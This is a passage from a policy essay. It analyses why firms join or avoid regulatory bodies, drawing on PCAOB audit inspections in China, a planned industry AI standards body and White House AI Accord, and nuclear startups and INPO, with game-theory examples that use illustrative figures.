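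The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but it is not a self-regulatory organisation. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, which is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations.

An audit firm in any country must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States or do a substantial part of the audit. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, the PCAOB's acting chairman George Botic recalled that Congress included foreign firms because the law's drafters thought leaving them out would create "a significant loophole" in the protection of American investors. Without the rule, a foreign company could have benefited from investors' trust in audited accounts while its auditor avoided the inspections that help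 justify that trust. Foreign auditors must accept inspection themselves, whereas foreign brokers can reach American institutions through a chaperone.

### Years of refusal

Chinese audit firms registered with the PCAOB but did not let it inspect them. The PCAOB needed their working papers, which record what an auditor checked and found. According to The Accountant, Chinese law required companies to keep business records in China, and laws on state secrets limited foreigners' access to audit papers. An auditor who handed over sensitive papers without permission could go to prison.

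The two governments negotiated on and off for years. In 2015 they tentatively agreed to trial inspections, but the talks then broke down, Accounting Today reported. China insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB saw them. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the board's reply that it had met similar legal requirements elsewhere and had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. By August 2022 more than 50 jurisdictions complied with its requirements, according to the SEC, and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not. Secrecy laws could therefore generally be overcome, but few of the other governments owned such large companies on American exchanges or saw the United States as a strategic rival.

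The SEC also put pressure on the auditors by bringing a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding documents. Each affiliate paid $500,000 in 2015 to settle it. This was a small sum for such firms, but even a much larger penalty would not have made it legal for them to hand over the documents. Chinese law required their government's permission, and the government had little to lose by refusing.

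### The delisting clock

In 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, which had listed in New York the year before, admitted that it had invented sales. That December, Congress passed the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Under the Act, the PCAOB must decide each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms, and the SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. The Act originally required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares after it had been identified three years in a row.

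The ban covers over-the-counter trading as well as exchanges, so a company cannot simply move its shares to a less regulated American market. The company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. Even one later year without inspection brings a second ban of at least five years, so it is risky to comply briefly and then return to the old auditor.

The Act gave each party a reason to want the dispute settled.

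| | What it could do | Loss from refusal before the Act | Loss from refusal after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | Hand over papers and risk prosecution in China | An occasional penalty | Its clients with American listings |
| Listed company | Lobby Beijing or change auditor | Very little | All American trading in its shares |
| Chinese government | Permit inspections | Very little | Its companies' access to American investors |

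In December 2021 the PCAOB formally decided that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The PCAOB (2021) counted 15 firms there that had signed audit reports for 191 public companies over the previous 13 months. These companies were worth about $1.9 trillion, including shares traded outside the United States, so the value directly exposed to an American ban was smaller. Because 2021 was the first year that counted toward a ban, trading bans could begin in 2024.

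### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) softened its stance in April 2022, according to the law firm Orrick (2022). That month it began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations the PCAOB had opened in March. On 26 August the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry.

The agreement met three demands. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect and which possible violations to investigate. Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep the information they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

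The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its word. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November, as the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They reviewed eight audits, deliberately including some that Beijing had previously treated as sensitive, among them audits of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, halfway through the work and at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

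Eight audits were a tiny share of the work that Chinese firms did for companies listed in America, but they were a good test of access because the inspectors chose the hardest cases. If Beijing would open the papers of a state-owned company, it was unlikely to withhold those of an online retailer. The test could not show whether Beijing would cooperate as fully once the immediate threat had passed.

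On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB decided that it had obtained complete access, which restarted the count of years toward a ban. Two weeks later, a new law shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, so China would have less time to negotiate if it obstructed inspections again.

### Why the threat was large enough

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). The timing supports her, though she had an obvious reason to praise Congress. China had refused access for more than a decade and agreed within two years of the Act. The Act was probably not the only reason, because China's leaders also wanted to reassure foreign investors during a difficult year for the economy.

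Applying the membership test from the opening section to Beijing instead of the firm shows how the Act changed the decision. Beijing should agree to inspections if m + pL + ΔR is greater than c, where c is here mainly the loss of secrecy and of control over foreign inspectors.

Inspection had some value of its own (m). Botic cited research by Nemit Shroff, which found that PCAOB inspections abroad made it easier for the inspected firms' clients to raise money. But this benefit had not been enough to persuade Beijing before 2020, so the example below leaves it out, along with ΔR.

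The 191 companies were worth $1.9 trillion in total; the other values in this example are assumed for illustration. Suppose a ban would have cut the companies' value by 5 per cent, or $95 billion. Many of their shareholders were foreign, so suppose Beijing counted only a fifth of this, $19 billion, as its own loss. The Act required the SEC to impose the ban and gave it no discretion, so p, the probability of a ban, was high, say 0.9. Beijing's expected loss was then $17.1 billion. Before the Act, p was close to zero, so the expected loss was almost nothing.

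Beijing could also reduce c, the cost of agreeing. Suppose it valued secrecy at $20 billion, of which $16 billion came from state-owned companies. It would refuse inspections, because pL, at $17.1 billion, is less than c. If the state-owned companies left the American market first, L might fall to $14 billion and pL to $12.6 billion, but c would fall to $4 billion, so Beijing would agree.

Events followed much the same order. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five of China's largest state-owned companies announced plans to delist from American exchanges. They included the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec and the insurer China Life. Two state-owned airlines followed in January 2023. These departures limited what later inspections could cover, but they would not have hidden the companies' past audits, since the PCAOB chose its sample partly from state-owned companies.

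### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its first reports on the two firms in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In these audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The combined deficiency rate was 87.5 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent across all audits the PCAOB inspected in 2022.

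A serious deficiency in an audit does not mean that the company's accounts were false. The inspectors reviewed only eight audits and chose them partly for their risk, so the results cannot show how common poor auditing was in China. The PCAOB had said in December that its preliminary findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries.

Access also led the PCAOB to fine PwC's mainland Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million in November 2023, after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

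It is less clear whether Chinese audits have improved. Botic said in 2025 that the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm. He was only "hopeful" that inspections would raise quality over time, but he cited a study by Phillip Lamoreaux that found access for PCAOB inspectors was associated with better audits, even in countries with a good regulator of their own.

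### Ways around the inspectors

A Chinese company can keep its American listing without using an auditor in China. Accounting Today reported that several companies had switched to American auditors by September 2022. The Act allows such a switch, which can be an improvement if the new auditor is competent and does the work itself. But the company's warehouses, banks and records are still in China, so an American auditor may rely on a local firm to check them.

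About 70 companies from mainland China went public in the United States between January and late September 2025, and firms outside China audited most of them. Botic said that the PCAOB would examine these audits closely. That December, the PCAOB punished an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China. This is a form of leakage, because an American auditor signs the report while the work is done in China by a firm that may never have registered.

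Caproasia's *China Authorities Reported Giving Instructions to State-Owned Firms* (2023) repeated reports that Chinese authorities had told state-owned companies to stop using the four big international audit networks, though the companies' subsidiaries abroad could continue to use them. If the reports were accurate, China was opening some audit firms to American inspectors while moving its most sensitive business away from the international networks.

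### Consent from Beijing and restraint in Washington

The PCAOB still needs Beijing's cooperation every year. In October 2026 its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a PCAOB head. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side would not lower its inspection standards in China and that full access remained the key to cooperation.

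The PCAOB has become weaker at home. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). A smaller inspectorate may find fewer faults even with complete access to audit firms.

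American listings may also be becoming less valuable to China. *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* (Wu, 2026) reported a record low number of new Chinese listings in the United States in the first half of 2026, though the CSRC's figures still showed a steady stream of companies wanting to list there. If more of them chose Hong Kong instead, L would fall and Beijing would lose less by refusing inspections.

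American politicians could weaken the threat in a different way. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC in July 2026 to restrict listed companies that the Defense Department considers Chinese military companies. They may have good security reasons, but Beijing gains nothing by admitting inspectors if the United States will exclude its companies anyway.

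Let q be the chance of exclusion even if China cooperates. The threat is then worth (p − q)L rather than pL. With the earlier figures of 0.9 for p and $14 billion for L, a q of 0.7 reduces the threat's value from $12.6 billion to $2.8 billion. That is less than the remaining $4 billion cost of inspection, so Beijing would refuse. A threat of exclusion therefore has to come with a promise of access that those who comply can believe.

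### What an AI case would need

A country would need two things to use this method on a foreign AI lab: a market that the lab values and an authority able to shut the lab out of it. The SEC could stop trading because it already regulated the exchanges and brokers that handled the shares. An AI regulator would need similar control over the lab's access to customers or investors.

The lab's home government would also have to permit the inspection. It would probably demand more in return than Beijing did, because a lab's model weights and training methods are more valuable to a rival than most audit papers. Under the 2022 arrangement, Chinese officials transferred the documents and arranged for witnesses to appear, but the PCAOB chose what to inspect. An AI agreement could similarly let the home government host the inspection while foreign inspectors choose the models and tests.

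Exclusion would also protect people less in AI than in auditing. When PetroChina left New York, American investors could no longer buy its shares there, so a bad audit was much less likely to hurt them. An AI lab that gives up its American customers can keep building a dangerous model, and an accident with it could still harm Americans.

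## The planned American AI standards body and who stays out of it

American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms because the SEC could stop trading in the shares of those firms' clients. No one has similar power to back the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Under an early version of the idea, the most capable models would eventually have had to pass a test before being sold in the United States. By September 2026 the three companies were preparing to go ahead without the government, which left other developers free to ignore the result.

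### From a required test to a private body

In April 2026 Thomas proposed in Lawfare, a legal publication, that AI developers regulate each other through a body like FINRA. Google published its own policy framework in June. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July, and the companies' later talks grew out of his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

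Hassabis called for an American body that would examine the most advanced models before developers released them. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

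Under his plan, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could offer it on the American market.

In the membership test, L (what a firm loses by staying out) would be close to zero in the voluntary phase. In the compulsory phase, it would be everything the developer could earn from the model in the United States. The voluntary phase would still be useful because tests of new AI systems are immature, and a bad test might fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Testers could find and correct such mistakes before a failed test could keep a developer out of the market.

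Companies can run the voluntary phase by themselves, but they need the government to close the American market to a rival. For a while, the government seemed interested. One plan for such a body became linked to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House also considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the American news site The Information.

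The order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since officials who already had doubts could point to two prominent executives who shared them. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it got further involved.

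The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they had apparently announced neither a launch nor a charter.

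### What SAFA would do

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people familiar with the plans, so the details may change. According to 李, it would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

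The companies have not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but members of the working group doubt that it has enough resources for increasingly complex models. If SAFA ran its own tests, the two bodies might duplicate each other's work or reach different conclusions about the same model.

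SAFA therefore keeps the voluntary half of Hassabis's plan and adds some useful work on incidents and audits. Its enforcement powers are still undefined, as Stan notes, but whatever the founders decide, they can bind only companies that agree. Their contract could fine members for releasing untested models, but a member could avoid later fines by resigning. A company that never signed could fail a SAFA test, or refuse to take one, and release its model anyway.

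The people the working group has discussed for chief executive, chair or similar posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Having people from both administrations would help SAFA work with either party. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When The Information published its report, the group had not yet approached some of these people.

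Respected leaders would make SAFA's judgements more persuasive, but they would not make it independent of the companies that fund it. Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have no government supervisor, and a developer that felt unfairly treated might have no recourse except the courts.

### The companies outside

SAFA's membership rules are also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations. SAFA would set benchmarks to determine which models need evaluation, and its standards might apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough. Even if SAFA declared that a Meta model had crossed the threshold, the evaluation would require Meta's agreement.

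Zuckerberg has given little sign that he would. According to ETV Bharat, he rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. This view has some merit, because a company knows its own models best, and labs that all used the same tests might all miss the same danger. But it doesn't protect other people from a company that misjudges its own product. It also doesn't address the harm that one developer's accident could do to the rest of the industry, a risk that pushed chemical and nuclear companies into their safety bodies.

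Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a different objection. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them, who could take part and whose interests they would protect.

Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reported plan gives him grounds for it. Three of the industry's strongest competitors would fund the body and help decide which models it evaluates. They could write rules that they can easily meet but that burden everyone else. A test that required a team of 50 specialists, for instance, would be routine for Google but might take up much of a smaller lab's research staff. Some people in the industry share this concern, fearing that SAFA will become a barrier to entry that shuts open-weight developers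 out of writing the standards.

Amodei (2026) had responded to a version of the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before Gomez's post. He wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation, even when critics accused it of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in its own favour, and that it had tried to put caution before speed. The plan to start with the most capable models is a more practical answer, because the founders would test their own products first. Neither answer gives Cohere a vote, however, and seats for smaller developers and a majority of directors from outside the industry would do more to meet the objection.

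SAFA's three founders already belong to an industry body with Meta, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. SAFA's founders want it to be able to do more than the forum, including taking a direct part in testing. The table compares membership of the forum, SAFA's reported working group and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

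| Developer | Frontier Model Forum (by 2024) | SAFA's reported working group | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Founder | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Founder | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Founder | No | No |
| Amazon | Joined 2024 | No | No |
| Meta | Joined 2024 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

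Only SAFA's three founders appear in every column. Meta joined a forum and signed an accord, so it does not object to every kind of collective promise. xAI's absence from SAFA is more surprising, because its owner, Elon Musk, responded to Amodei's September essay by posting "Dario is right". That post did not commit xAI to anything, but as a SAFA member it would have to pay for testing and might have to postpone a release.

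Outsiders can also save money by waiting. If SAFA cost $150 million a year (an invented figure) and its three founders split the cost equally, each would pay $50 million. If Meta and xAI joined, each of the five would pay $30 million. By staying out, Meta would save $30 million and still benefit whenever SAFA prevented an accident. Olson expected small firms to leave the cost of a shared benefit to large ones, but here the likely free riders include Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

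### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it also provides for oversight by company boards.

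The Accord is voluntary, and a "morally binding" promise is one that no court will enforce. For two months it also had few deadlines. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed on dates for four undertakings, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Undertaking | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
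| Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last of these is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting by then. But the dates make the Accord easier to check than a general promise of robust controls would be. In January, for example, a journalist can ask Meta for the name of its auditor.

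Zuckerberg could sign the Accord without giving up his objection to SAFA because under it each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board, and no rival or common body judges its models. But six companies may end up with six different standards. One auditor might spend months trying to make a model break out of its test environment, while another might check that the company has a written policy on breakouts, and both could report that the controls were adequate.

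SAFA could help with this if it accredited the auditors and told them what to test. Meta could then hire a SAFA-accredited auditor without joining SAFA, much as a company can use an accountant without belonging to the accountants' professional body. The timetable makes this difficult, because the signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December and SAFA may not exist until 2027. By the time SAFA has standards, each signatory may have an auditor it likes and be reluctant to switch.

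A company that breaks the Accord would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure could be expensive for some companies. Nvidia, for instance, needs American export licences to sell its most advanced chips in some countries. But the government has not said that it would punish anyone for missing a date, so the possibility of punishment is unlikely to change much. In the membership test, both p and L are probably small.

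### Releasing a model while rivals wait

The hardest part of joining a body like SAFA may be the delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for shared standards partly because a lab that pauses without knowing what its rivals are doing may lose ground to them. A simplified example with invented figures shows how strong this pressure could be.

Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day. A safety review would remove the risk that a model causes an accident, but delay its release by 30 days. During that month, a lab earns $8 million a day if its model is the only new one on sale and $5 million a day if both are. Each unreviewed release adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost each lab $10 billion through lost customers and harsh new laws, so the expected cost to each lab is $100 million per unreviewed release.

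The table gives the expected result for one lab, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival waits for review | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits for review | 0 | −100 |
| Lab releases at once | 240 − 100 = 140 | 150 − 200 = −50 |

The lab is better off releasing at once, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both skip the review and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would help both labs, but each would have a reason to break it.

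If the rival belongs to SAFA and keeps its promise, an outsider that skips the review makes $140 million. An expected penalty above $140 million would make the outsider wait, but SAFA cannot fine outsiders.

In the second phase of Hassabis's plan, a lab without a pass could not sell its model to Americans, so an early release would earn money only abroad. If a quarter of the lab's sales were outside the United States, the early release would bring in $60 million and cost $100 million in expected damage. The lab would do better to wait, and the government would not have to fine anyone. This would stop working once foreign sales passed about 42 per cent of the total, because the head start abroad would then be worth more than $100 million.

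SAFA could also make the review shorter. Hassabis proposed that developers submit models up to 30 days before release, and a lab could use much of that time to prepare its launch. If the review delayed the release by only 10 days, the outsider's head start would be worth $80 million. That is less than the $100 million in expected damage, so the outsider would have reason to submit its model voluntarily. In this example, any delay under 12.5 days needs no enforcement.

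That result depends on how much the lab has to lose. A smaller lab with $2 billion at stake would lose an expected $20 million from an unreviewed release, since it cannot lose more than it has. It would still gain $80 million from a 10-day head start, so it would release at once. So would a lab whose managers think the chance of an accident is far below 1 per cent. Huang has said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", and an executive who believes that will see much less reason to wait.

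Longer delays are harder to sustain. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a six-week delay held up a release in the example, a rival that did not wait would come out $236 million ahead. SAFA might therefore persuade several labs to accept a short test before release but fail to achieve what Amodei most wants, which is to slow the development of new models.

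Caution does bring a lab some benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

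If Amodei is right, researchers can impose a loss on labs that stay out of SAFA by refusing to work for them. The evidence is his account of his company's recruiting, which he has an interest in telling. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI closely, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. thezvi also considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so a rival that matched it would still be dangerous. Talented people who think safety concerns are exaggerated can also go to a lab that shares their view.

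### What could make a developer join

Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that SAFA has not approved. A bank that wants a model to handle its customers' accounts cannot test it very well for dangerous behaviour, but could rely on a report from an accredited auditor. Business customers already press developers to carry ordinary insurance, so also requiring a safety report would be a small addition. This pressure would work best on developers that sell mainly to other businesses, such as Cohere. It would have much less effect on Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, and almost none on a developer that gives its model away.

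Cloud companies could apply much more pressure. Training an advanced model requires thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If all three refused to serve a developer outside SAFA, it might be unable to train its next model. This resembles NASD's rule against giving non-members the dealer price and has the same weakness, because any supplier that served outsiders could gain the business the others refused. It would also fall on the wrong companies, since startups generally have to rent, while Meta and xAI have built large data centres of their own. And Google would be denying a service to its own competitors, which would support Gomez's accusation of a cartel and invite an antitrust suit.

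The federal government could make SAFA's tests a condition of its own purchases. It can set many purchasing conditions without a new act of Congress, and SAFA's members would be less exposed to complaints about competition because the government, not a rival, would be turning the developer away. If joining SAFA cost a lab $20 million a year more than it gained, the lab would join to keep its federal contracts only if they made it more than that. The government could strengthen the incentive by applying the condition to its contractors too, so that an aircraft manufacturer could not use an untested model on a military project. Even then, a developer with mostly private customers could stay out.

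Purchasing rules would also need support from an administration that has shown little enthusiasm for AI regulation. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", and Duball concluded from the Accord that the United States would keep to self-regulation. A later president could take a different view, but could also cancel any conditions this one set.

A federal statute is the only measure that could reach every developer selling in the United States. Amodei's November essay outlines one, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent safety tests. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful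 new model to help build its successor.

Such a law would do what Hassabis intended for his second phase and much more. It might not require anyone to join SAFA, because a government agency could do the testing or choose the testers. Congress could instead copy the brokers' system and require every frontier developer to belong to a registered standards body under federal supervision. Government control of the testing would remove Gomez's worry that rivals would control it. Mandatory membership would let the industry supply most of the money and expertise, as Hassabis wanted. It would also let Congress protect members' cooperation from antitrust suits. Amodei has asked for a limited exemption of that kind, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

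Some members of Congress think both approaches are too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI systems too powerful for humans to control. The bill would leave SAFA with little to do for the most powerful systems, though the government would still need somebody to determine which systems the ban covered.

Individual states might act before Congress does. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from passing their own, and thezvi notes that he presents his five principles as a minimum. A large state could require developers to pass an approved test before offering a model to its residents, and few developers would want to give up the California market. But meeting different tests in several states could be very expensive, and some companies might then support a single federal standard to replace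 them.

Companies outside SAFA may already have obstructed one government plan. If 李's account is correct, Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stop the executive order that would have given SAFA official backing. Their companies then signed an accord that let them choose their own auditors. They could also resist a federal statute by fighting over its scope. AI developers have no existing licence or registration that Congress could use to define who is covered, so every company near the line it drew would have a reason to argue that it falls outside.

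## Startups in nuclear power and AI

Any law on frontier AI has to settle which developers are too small to cover. Small companies are also an issue for INPO, which wants the new reactor startups to join, but several doubt that an organisation built around large power plants will suit them.

In April 2026 E&E News asked the nine companies in the Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program, which helps private firms build test reactors quickly, whether they planned to join INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one belonged even to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is separate from the full membership that plant operators hold.

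| Company | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, perhaps that year |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Had not committed but might join |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that it was "too early" to commit before Aalo knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. The NRC did not publish its proposed rules for such reactors until 1 May. In the meantime, Aalo said it would keep using INPO's best practices, so it could benefit from some of INPO's work without joining.

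The suggestion that cost deters startups comes from Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, not from the companies. He expected newcomers to question any spending that does not directly earn money. This is plausible for companies with small reactors. Aalo is developing a 10-megawatt reactor, according to East Idaho News' *INL, Idaho leaders and U.S. Energy Secretary launch 'golden age'* (2026). At the illustrative price used earlier, it would sell about $2.4 million of electricity a year, compared with $237 million for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. INPO's 2010 budget was nearly $1 million per reactor, about 0.4 per cent of the large reactor's annual sales but about 40 per cent of the small one's.

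INPO would presumably charge a small plant less, and a data centre might pay more than $30 per megawatt-hour for reliable power. But inspecting a plant with a hundredth of the output takes more than a hundredth of the work. The benefit of inspection may shrink more than the work does. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, whereas a month's lost sales at the 10-megawatt reactor would be about $200,000.

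Startups also need to protect their designs. Place acknowledged this in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) and said INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them. By April, INPO had signed agreements with seven companies outside the supplier programme and begun talks with five more. It also invites newcomers to join an advisory committee and points to its work at Shidao Bay in China, where it helped bring an unconventional gas-cooled reactor into operation.

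Place mainly argues that one serious accident would hurt the whole industry, but a startup can free-ride on other companies' good record. Its investors may still accept this argument, because a company with one unproven design could lose everything if public opinion turned against nuclear power.

The NRC's plans to reduce plant inspections make the gap more worrying. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the reduction partly by citing the industry's own safety culture, and he described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A startup outside INPO could get less scrutiny from both INPO and the NRC. The NRC could prevent this by reducing inspections only at plants that INPO also inspects, which would give startups a reason to join.

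### When the insurance condition would apply

The startups have gone ahead before these questions are settled. Antares's reactor reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 4 June, and Valar's did so on 18 June. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, counted Aalo's as the fourth new department-authorised reactor to reach criticality by 4 July. Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, reported that Oklo's became the fifth to reach criticality in August.

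The chain that ties utilities to INPO begins with an NRC licence. Pilot reactors do not need one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), so the NRC's insurance rule does not apply to them at this stage. INPO had not decided what role it would have with these reactors when Place spoke to Gallier in January.

A company that wants to sell nuclear power commercially normally needs the NRC's approval (U.S. Department of Energy, *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization*, 2026). It must then insure against the cost of cleaning up its site, and NEIL, the usual insurer, requires INPO membership. McArdle (2020), in *NEIL Perspectives*, told microreactor developers that the required coverage was $1.06 billion for a reactor of any size.

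That is no longer true for every plant. An operator licensed under the NRC's new Part 53 rules, which took effect on 29 April 2026, may insure for its own plant's estimated clean-up cost if that is lower than the old minimum, according to eCFR. If the estimate for a small reactor were $40 million, an operator that set this sum aside instead of buying a policy would give up $2 million a year at a 5 per cent return, compared with $53 million under the old minimum. A well-funded startup could afford this and so avoid NEIL and its INPO condition.

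Most startups would probably still want NEIL's cover, because lenders are unlikely to finance a reactor that nobody will insure. Nuclear Engineering International warns that scarce insurance may hold back new reactors more than their designs do. NEIL has reason to be strict with newcomers, because it wants each insured plant to present about the same risk. The insurance condition should therefore bind startups that borrow heavily or build larger plants, but it may miss the smallest and richest ones.

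Startups have another reason to deal with INPO because it runs the process that accredits utilities' training programmes. *New Regulatory Frameworks* (Facemire, 2026) reports that under Part 53, a company that uses INPO's accreditation needs no separate NRC approval of its programme. The NRC had not yet reviewed an alternative programme for operators of advanced reactors, so a company that chose one might face delay. A startup in a hurry might value faster approval more than INPO's advice.

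In July 2026 TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates and others, became the first advanced reactor company to gain full INPO membership. It is not in the pilot programme, so none of the nine pilot companies had full membership by then. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming and intends to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Lisay's *Marsh structures insurance for TerraPower nuclear project* reports that its construction insurance came from ordinary commercial insurers as well as nuclear pools. TerraPower therefore seems to have joined well before the site-insurance rule could force it to, perhaps because a company building a large plant with an opening date has more use for INPO's help than one building a small test reactor.

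A bill published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would remove limits on the Energy Department's authority outside federal sites. If companies could eventually sell power under that authority alone, they might never need the NRC licence that the insurance condition depends on.

### What AI laws measure

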